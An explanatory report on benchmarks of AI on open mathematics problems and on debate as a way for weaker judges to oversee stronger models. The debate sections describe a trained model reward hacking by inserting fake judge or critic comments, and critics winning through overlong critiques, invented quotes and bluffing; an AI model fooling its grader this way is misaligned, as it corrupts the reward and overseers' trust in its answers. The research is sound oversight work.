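AI companies usually announce the problems their models solve and say little about the ones they don't. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) therefore offers its list of open problems as a "denominator", a total against which to count these successes. The list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, began in early 2026 with 14 problems and grew to 50 in July. It is separate from the original FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers.

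Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians decides which are notable enough. A problem in the lowest tier, "moderately interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution to a problem in the highest tier would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

Every problem comes with a program, called a verifier, that tests proposed solutions. One of the problems asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Here is one of order 4:

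```
+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +
```

Multiplying the second and third rows position by position gives +1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to 0. The products must add up to 0 for every pair of rows. According to an 1893 conjecture, such a matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of 4. From 2005 until August 2026, 668 was the smallest such order for which nobody had found one (*Constructing Hadamard matrices*, 2026).

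To test a proposed matrix, a program confirms that it has 668 rows of 668 entries, all +1 or −1, and then multiplies every pair of rows entry by entry. There are 222,778 pairs, so this takes about 149 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. The test doesn't depend on how the matrix was found. Finding the matrix is much harder, because there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill the grid, a number with more than 134,000 digits, so nobody can try them all.

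Other verifiers give less certainty. If a problem asks for a construction that works for every positive integer, no program can test every case. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the post that launched the pilot, describes a substitute in which the model must supply an algorithm and the verifier runs it on integers that have no known construction and are too large for a blind search. Passing is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but not proof.

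Epoch AI adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it. A verifier program that tests only the finished object can have a bug, or it can accept an object that avoids the difficulty the problem was meant to pose. It also can't detect whether the solution relied on an overlooked published result or on a huge computer search that needed little mathematical insight.

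Epoch runs each leading model four times on every problem. In each run, the model can produce up to a million tokens (pieces of words) and use Python, a command line and web search. Epoch tests the verifiers on easier variants that have known solutions, but this didn't catch every fault. In July, Epoch dropped two problems because their verifiers were too likely to miss correct solutions. One was to find an algorithm that recognizes knots that a single crossing change can untie, and it had been the pilot's example of a breakthrough.

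Some of the problems may be impossible, either because the object doesn't exist or because it is too large for the verifier to handle. Epoch roughly guesses that this is true of 10% to 40% of the list. One doubtful entry asked for a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, which would disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. An internal OpenAI model constructed such spaces in December 2026, so that object at least exists.

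Epoch retires each problem once somebody solves it, because later models could look up the solution. It doesn't give models a percentage score. The benchmark can therefore show that AI has solved a problem of a certain difficulty, but not whether next year's model is better than this year's.

### How many problems AI has solved

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), AI had solved three of 50 problems as of 31 July. Less than two weeks later, Levent Alpöge posted a Hadamard matrix of order 668 on X. *New Hadamard matrices* (2026) calls this "one-tweet mathematics" because the post was practically the result itself. Alpöge credited two other people and Claude, and the team also found matrices for every other order up to 2,000 where one had been missing. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, provided later reports didn't reveal a large human contribution to the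 main ideas.

Another solution that month was harder to classify. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M₂₃, one of the 26 exceptions in the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians had found polynomials for the other 25 in the 1980s, and Epoch guessed that an expert would need three to twelve months to find the last one. *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, by Huang, Jackson and colleagues, gives an explicit polynomial.

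They had used AI, and one of them said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. A verifier makes it easy to agree that a solution is right, but people still have to decide who gets credit for it. Epoch first recorded this one as a human solution. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and suggested counting these as AI solutions if a study needs only two categories. On that basis, AI had solved at least four of the problems by mid-September, and probably more, since Epoch gave several problems the new label.

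The list has also changed. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported in March that AI had settled a conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson about hypergraphs. They had failed to prove it in 2019 and in several later attempts, and Brian planned to publish the solution. In July, Epoch removed the problem because it judged, in hindsight, that the problem was not notable enough. That judgment may be fair, but Epoch had rated the problems in advance partly to avoid changing its standards after the fact. A reader who sees only the current list would miss the benchmark's first success.

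Epoch also sells access to the verifiers to help pay for the mathematicians' work, and by November OpenAI was the only buyer. Buyers must tell Epoch if a verifier accepts a solution, but they don't have to report failed attempts. Outsiders can therefore calculate what share of the problems a company has solved, but not what share of its attempts succeeded, because it could have made thousands of failed attempts without their knowing.

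### Open problems that need a proof

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they can't go on a list of this kind. Epoch acknowledges that its list favors combinatorics and number theory, and problems that ask for a concrete object or algorithm. AI may be unusually good at these problems. A test limited to them would also miss much of what models can already do, such as the general proofs that made up most of OpenAI's October release.

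*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses Lean to include problems that need a proof. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogs problems posed by Paul Erdős, and sits on the editorial board of Epoch's other list. He picked 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and that he considered interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove a Lean statement of the conjecture. Lean can check a proof that no object with the required properties exists, whereas the verifiers can only accept an object that works.

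Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean, compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and replays the proof through Lean's kernel, so a model can't pass by changing a definition or adding an axiom. Bloom reviewed the statements that AI had newly formalized, but they may still contain mistakes.

Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, only an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and that four other models solved none.

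Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups. The model solved three more problems, for a total of five, leaving 63 unsolved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. The model solved Problem 74 in all six attempts, Problem 1 in only two of four, and two other problems in one of three attempts each, so a single attempt can fail on a problem that the model is able to solve.

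Some failures may be due more to the difficulty of writing a proof in Lean than to the mathematics. OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used. A model with a $300 budget could find such an argument and still score zero. The 3% figure reliably measures the share of problems with accepted proofs, but it probably underestimates the share the model could solve on paper.

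### UQ: unanswered questions from the web

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted questions that people had really asked, including ones outside mathematics. To build *UQ*, they started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites in the Stack Exchange network, where users answer one another's questions and vote on them.

Simple rules removed almost 99% of these questions, leaving 33,916 that were at least two years old and had many views, many votes and no answers. GPT-4o then tried to answer each one, and another model, o4-mini, judged the question together with the attempted answer. o4-mini judged three times whether the question was clear, solvable in principle and objective, and all three judgments had to be yes on each point. It also had to estimate no more than a 40% chance that the attempted answer was right and no more than a 70% chance that an expert could solve the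 question. Human reviewers cut the remaining 7,685 questions to 500.

Almost four fifths of the final questions are about science, mostly mathematics. One asks for the largest possible volume of a polyhedron whose edges have a total length of 1. Questions from the science-fiction site may ask for a book's title, given half-remembered parts of its plot, which tests searching more than reasoning.

Nie and colleagues screen the answers with combinations of model checks, which they call validators. Their standard validator has three stages:

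1. A model reads the answer and works out what question it seems to address, then compares this with the real question.
2. It looks for factual, logical and arithmetical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The model repeats each check three times, and the answer moves on only if every verdict is favorable.

This approach relies on models being better at judging answers than at producing them. To test that, Nie and colleagues used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key. o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly and judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a coin flip would give the right verdict half the time.

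In a later test on 500 answers, about 65 were right, so rejecting all of them would have been correct 87% of the time. The best validator was correct 85.4% of the time. It was still more useful than rejecting everything, because it picked out a group of answers that were more likely to be right. The error rates below follow from the scores that Nie and colleagues report for the test:

| Validator | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that were right |
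|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple prompt | 89% | 9% | 13% |
| o3, one simple prompt | 45% | 22% | 21% |
| o3, three stages | 11% | 66% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, three stages, both must accept | 6% | 75% | 40% |

The last validator accepted about one wrong answer in 18, yet most of the answers it accepted were wrong because wrong answers far outnumbered right ones. It also rejected three quarters of the right answers. Extra checks didn't reliably help. With five rounds instead of three, o3 rejected more of the right answers, and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were right.

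Nie and colleagues also found that different validators ranked the same five models in very different orders. Only the strongest o3 validator in that comparison matched the true ranking. They concluded that they couldn't build a leaderboard from validators alone, so UQ ranks models by the answers people have confirmed.

At launch in August 2025, the top model, o3 Pro, passed the validator on 75 of the 500 questions, or 15%. Across all the models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. Experts or the people who originally asked the questions checked answers to 91 of these and confirmed ten, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validator had missed.

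Only 11% of the checked questions had a right answer, far below the 40% that the best validator reached on exam questions. Unsolved questions are harder, so fewer answers are right before screening. At the best validator's error rates, about 12% of the accepted answers would be right if only 3% of the original answers were.

The leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* had changed little by June 2026, and the total number of solved questions was still ten. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, with 88 questions or 17.6%, but no confirmed answers. It ranked sixth, behind models including o3 Pro, which had four confirmed answers. UQ checks only some of the answers that pass, so GPT-5's zero doesn't mean that experts found all 88 wrong. Screening is as fast as the models, but scores rise only when qualified volunteers review answers, and few seem to have done so since the launch.

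### A random sample of conjectures

Famous problems and popular questions are unusual because many people have already tried them. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, instead sampled conjectures from ordinary mathematics papers. They used OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures that a program extracts each week from new preprints. dlscience (2026) launched the collection in March with 890 conjectures.

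By 21 June it contained 3,030 conjectures that GPT-5 Mini had labeled as open. Jenne and colleagues removed those from papers outside their mathematics categories and had GPT-5.4 recheck whether the rest were open, which left 1,924. They then drew 200 papers at random and one random conjecture from each, so that papers with more conjectures didn't count more.

GPT-5.6 Sol tried each conjecture first, with the full paper and web search. It had to return a proof, a counterexample or the verdict "unresolved", under instructions that a proof with a gap was far worse than an honest "unresolved". GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the unresolved conjectures, with the earlier attempt as notes but no web search. GPT-6 Astra Pro tried whatever was left. The median cost of an attempt was between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the round.

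| Round | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |

Together, the models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each answer then audited it. For a proof, the auditor had to restate the claim exactly, check the decisive steps, and confirm that every outside theorem applied. It could fill in small routine details if it listed them, but had to report the first serious failure instead of repairing it. It could also return "inconclusive" or find a counterexample to the conjecture. For a proposed counterexample, the auditor recomputed the key quantities from the original definitions.

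About 84% of the answers passed, including all 17 from the last round. Jenne and colleagues read the audits for obvious problems, but no expert verified the mathematics. They warn against treating the results as a rate of newly solved problems. A fresh copy of a model has the same knowledge gaps as the original, so it may accept the same false step.

Even if every audit was right, many of the answers added little. The models classified roughly 60% of the approved counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. Some, such as a graph with a single vertex or a group with a single element, were so simple that the authors had probably meant to exclude them. A typical audit comment was that a counterexample seemed to exploit a missing assumption. This is the problem of statement fidelity again, but here the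 gap is between what the authors wrote and what they meant.

The third round produced fewer counterexamples, and five of the six required a choice that wasn't obvious. These ratings also came from models, but they are plausible because the easy counterexamples would have turned up in the first round.

GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of Bloom's 68 problems, while the three GPT models proposed answers to 62% of the random conjectures. Part of the difference comes from the budget, the number of attempts and the check, since a Lean kernel is much stricter than a model auditor. But the problems also differ greatly. Specialists have worked on many of Bloom's problems for decades, while a conjecture at the end of a new paper may be one its authors never seriously tried to prove. Neither percentage measures how well AI solves "open problems" in general, since the term covers both kinds of problem.

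### Open problems that somebody had already solved

A problem can also stay on a list of open problems after somebody has solved it. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers.

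The searches were still useful, because mathematicians had lost track of these solutions and Bloom could now correct the entries. But finding a proof in the literature is a different skill from inventing one, and a benchmark that counts both will overstate a model's ability to invent proofs. Suppose a list has 100 problems, ten of which have forgotten solutions. A model that finds eight of those solutions and proves two new results will appear to have solved ten open problems.

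All the lists described here can include questions that have already been answered, though to different degrees. A question in UQ has no answer on its Stack Exchange site, but the answer may be in a journal. Nie and colleagues reply that such an answer would still help the person who asked. That is a good reason to keep the question, but not to count the answer as a discovery. In the random sample, two models had labeled every conjecture as open, yet a later version of the paper or another preprint had already settled nine of the conjectures that the models went on to prove. In three of the nine cases, the model also gave an argument of its own. Someone therefore has to compare the proof with the earlier paper to learn what the model contributed.

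Taking away web access doesn't stop a model from drawing on an old paper, which may have been in its training data. Knowing how hard specialists have tried to solve a problem is more helpful. Epoch asks the mathematicians who propose its problems how many people have made a serious attempt, and for the M₂₃ problem the answer was five to ten.

Erdős's problems vary a great deal in how much attention mathematicians have given them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) traces AI's greatest mathematical successes to these problems. Bloom, however, considers many of the solved ones obscure. Mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular, and the solutions needed only straightforward changes to familiar techniques. He excepts a few, including the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of numerous papers. Specialists who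 kept working on a problem like that would probably have heard of any existing solution, so an overlooked one is much less likely.

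## Debate: two models argue before a less informed judge

Most of the checks so far need a person or program to judge a whole answer. In debate, a second model looks for a flaw in the answer and points it out to the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. The judge's verdict on the debate can also be used to score the answer.

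In the simplest version, two models see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A judge then picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues regarded this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### How a dispute narrows to one point

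Suppose a model called Alice submits a ten-page proof that a function f, defined for x from 0 to 1, is continuous (roughly, its graph has no jumps). The judge knows some calculus but can't follow all ten pages. A second model, Bob, earns a reward if the judge rejects the proof.

1. Bob attacks Lemma 4, which concludes that f is continuous because it is the limit of a sequence of continuous functions. He points out that the functions xⁿ are continuous too, but their limit is 0 for every x below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1.
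2. Alice replies that her sequence converges uniformly. For any margin of error, there is a single number N such that every function after the Nth is within that margin of f at all x. A standard theorem then guarantees that f is continuous. She cites page 6 for the existence of N.
3. Bob answers that page 6 chooses a different N for each x. It takes N = 1 at x = 0 and N larger than 1/x everywhere else.
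4. The judge looks at that line. As x gets close to 0, 1/x grows without limit, so this choice gives no single N that works for every x.

The judge can now reject the proof after reading one line of it. The function may still be continuous, because a flawed proof can have a true conclusion. If the proof had been sound, Alice could have answered each of Bob's objections. The judge would then have some reason to trust the proof, depending on how good Bob is at finding flaws.

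Irving and colleagues give an example in which debate greatly reduces the checking a judge has to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second half. She then claims two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges 9 to 12. She claims one in 9 and 10 and one in 11 and 12, and Bob challenges 9 and 10. Alice now has to say which of those two numbers is prime. If she says 9, the judge can refute her by dividing it by 3. Narrowing the range to one number takes four choices for 16 numbers and about 30 for a billion.

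In terms of complexity theory, a judge who can quickly check a single answer can handle the problems in NP. With enough rounds of debate, the same judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger. But the proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take an unlimited amount of computing.

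The 2018 paper also included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### QuALITY: judges who can't read the story

The first successful experiments in ordinary language used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the software marked genuine quotes so the judge could trust them. The judge could end the debate at any point and received a small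 penalty for each extra round.

The baseline was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for a randomly chosen answer while the judge asks questions. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn it wrote 16 arguments, and a second model picked the most persuasive one. These are the judges' accuracies in both experiments:

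| Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (same) | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Same | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges in the human debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average, but their accuracy was within about nine percentage points of the best that Michael and colleagues thought possible. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was a poor debater and a poor consultant. It often repeated quotes it had already used, and judges chose the correct answer more often when it defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one.

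Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Consultants have no opponent to rebut their false arguments. Human judges' confidence was a fair guide to their accuracy. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate.

### From hidden text to gaps in skill

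In a benchmark for hard proofs, by contrast, the judge can read the whole answer but may not be skilled enough to see what is wrong with it.

If the judge lacks only information, a debater can supply it. When the question is why a character left the ship, the honest debater can quote the sentence that explains it, and any judge who can read will understand it. The dishonest debater can't forge a quote, because the software checks it. It is harder to make up for a judge's lack of skill. If the honest debater points out that a cited theorem holds only "almost everywhere", the dishonest debater can reply that the exceptions don't matter here, and the judge may need much of the skill they lack to decide who is right. Debate helps only if the debaters can continue until they reach a point that this judge can settle.

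The judge's accuracy without a debate also differs. A judge who hasn't read the story starts out guessing, so almost any reliable evidence will help. When the judge can see the whole problem, they may already do well alone, and a clever argument for the wrong answer can lower their accuracy.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations with nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote the arguments, and various models judged them. Debate beat consultancy in every task. When the text was hidden from the judges, debate also beat answering without help for every judge but the weakest. Judges did better still when they could read the text themselves.

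When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate mostly lost its advantage over the judge answering alone. On the text-only tasks of this kind, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it chose. Judges noticed its mistakes much more often when an opponent argued against it, but they also rejected more of its right answers, which can still be worthwhile on hard questions.

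### Disputed factual claims

Those experiments used older models, and the judges on QuALITY had no opinion before the debate began. Researchers have since tested claims that judges may already have a view on. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat consultancy for all five kinds of judges it tested, in one case by 19 percentage points. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%. Models told to judge as a particular kind of person did best, reaching 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's persona.

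Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for their answer before and after the debate. They wrote pairs of claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for these aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, taking three turns of up to 100 words on each side. The study collected 507 human judgments in total, and each person saw only one debate.

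Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the judges may still have ended up no better than a coin flip. The percentages match 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 judges, and the 95% Wilson interval for 53 out of 92 runs from about 47% to 67%. Since the judges started below 50%, some of them could also have improved just by becoming less sure and guessing again. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so guessing again wouldn't have raised its accuracy.

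When Carro and colleagues asked judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. The largest improvement, from 45.8% to 65.3%, came from combining several judges' votes and giving confident judges more weight.

When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite significant. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and more chances to be misled by it.

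### Code, puzzles and mathematics

A program can check solutions to coding problems and puzzles, so researchers can measure a judge's errors exactly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic, another copy of that model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, so its disadvantage was in skill.

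Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. An F1 score for wrong answers is high only if the judge catches most of them and rejects few right ones. Macro-F1 averages this with the matching score for right answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic:

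| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. The first Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, debate reduced the false accept rate by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed the false reject rate.

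Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The proposer was better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairs, but debate failed in two of them, so that advantage was not enough. The judge also had to check the criticism, and in the two failed pairs judges tended to summarize it instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but anyone planning to use debate can measure beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and whether the judge checks the criticism.

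Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single criticism provided nearly all of the benefit. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. had also found that extra rounds didn't help. These experiments support giving the judge a good critic, but they provide little evidence for longer debates that narrow a dispute step by step, perhaps because these problems were short enough to settle with one objection.

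Debate may matter more when developers use the judge's verdicts as a training reward. The section on model graders described how a model can learn to write wrong proofs that its grader accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They kept the answer key out of training so they could use it to measure how often the judge was wrong.

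Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or from a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, it did this in about 90% of its answers. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and the critic's reward was one minus the solver's. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards from the answer key, and it stayed near its peak as training continued. The two-point gain is small, but the stability is useful because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

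The critic learned to exploit the judge too. With no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, which leaves little room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotes and bluffed, though adding a rebuttal from the solver helped. The problems used in the experiment had short final answers, so the results don't show that debate would work for proofs.

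### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw in the opponent's argument. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics questions under successively improved rules. The new rules countered several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater made an ambiguous claim and later changed its meaning, the opponent could question a saved copy of that debater, which didn't know how the debate had continued. But none of the rules solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither side can locate.

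A dishonest debater can support a false answer with claims that sound plausible and have perhaps an even chance of being true, then support each of those claims in the same way, and so on. Some step must be false, but even the debater doesn't know which.

Suppose a dishonest debater makes an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps. Unless the judge happens to check the false step, the judge can't tell the two cases apart.

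For example, a computer can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, even though finding its factors may be practically impossible. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but would have to find a factor to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. In their physics debates, they saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

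A debate over a research proof can also leave the judge with no narrow claim to rule on. This would have happened with the American and Japanese topologists mentioned earlier, because they couldn't find the error in each other's proofs.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't matter. This class is much smaller than PSPACE because real debaters have limited computing power.

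### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She breaks that claim down, and the process repeats until a person can judge the last claim directly.

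Suppose Alice offers ten claims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. In a one-round version, Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low. If the claim is true, she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points, and if it is false, she loses 0.9. On average she gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She also gets zero on average if she says that 90% is too high. So obfuscation doesn't help her, and Bob only has to be honest about his uncertainty. Under the older rules, he would have had to identify the false claim, which he would have done correctly one time in ten.

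Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can counter a dishonest Alice, on average, with not much more computing than she uses. But the bound on his computing contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims at each level. That factor is 512 for three claims and over a billion for ten, so Alice has to break her argument into only a few claims at each level.

An honest Alice can win only under two assumptions. She must know the right answer to every smaller claim in her argument, and the argument must be stable. Let ε be the largest chance that any one of the smaller claims is wrong. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if

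chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

for every possible ε, even if the errors tend to occur together in the most damaging way. A low ρ means that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An argument with ten essential steps is less stable. If exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each step has a 10% chance of error (ε), but the conclusion is certain to lose its support. So ρ is 10, the number of steps.

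That is a problem for mathematics, because a typical proof needs every step. The protocol clearly saves work over checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims at each level. Alice would need a more redundant argument, like a programmer who supplies many overlapping tests. If her only argument is fragile, she loses even when it is correct. A benchmark using this protocol would therefore accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

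In July 2026, a revised version corrected an error that the original definition of stability had caused in the theory's main theorem.

### Critique-resilient benchmarking

Researchers can also use disputes between models to build a benchmark without an answer key. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) count an answer as correct if no critic has convincingly shown it to be wrong. They call such an answer critique-resilient. The models write the questions as well as the answers:

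1. A model writes a question and its own answer. The other models look for faults in both, and a single confirmed fault removes the question.
2. Each of the other models answers the remaining questions. The author of a question either accepts an answer or criticizes it.
3. A criticism has to identify a specific error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check. A critic can also argue that the question itself is defective, which removes the question if the claim holds up.
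4. The two models debate the criticism for up to five turns each, and then the models that weren't involved vote on it. If they disagree, a person decides.

The human judge therefore rules on a narrow claim, such as whether a counterexample refutes a lemma. The model that answered wins if no criticism of its answer succeeds, and the model that wrote the question wins if a criticism succeeds or the other model can't answer.

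A simple percentage of wins would be misleading, because some questions are harder than others. Marro and colleagues therefore use a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors by the results of their matches. In its basic form, each competitor has a strength s, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal strengths give a 50% chance, and a larger gap gives the stronger side a better chance. In the benchmark, a model plays against a question:

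P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the strength of the model that answers, α is the strength of the question's author, and δ is how much harder the question is than that author's usual ones. Suppose the author's strength is 0.5. The chances that an answer survives would then be:

| Model answering | Usual question (δ = 0) | Harder question (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (β = 1.5) | 73% | 50% |
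| Weak (β = −0.5) | 27% | 12% |

The researchers observe only who won, so they estimate the strengths that best explain the results. If a model's answers survive 80% of the time on questions with α + δ = 0, its β is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the researchers set the average β to zero. They also pull all the estimates toward zero, because a model that won every match would otherwise have an infinite estimate.

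Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven answered it, which produced 352 questions and 2,464 answers. The human rulings took about 90 hours, or a little over two minutes per answer. First Proof's referees needed half a day or more for each report, but the problems Marro and colleagues used were probably much easier, and the models settled many disputes without human help.

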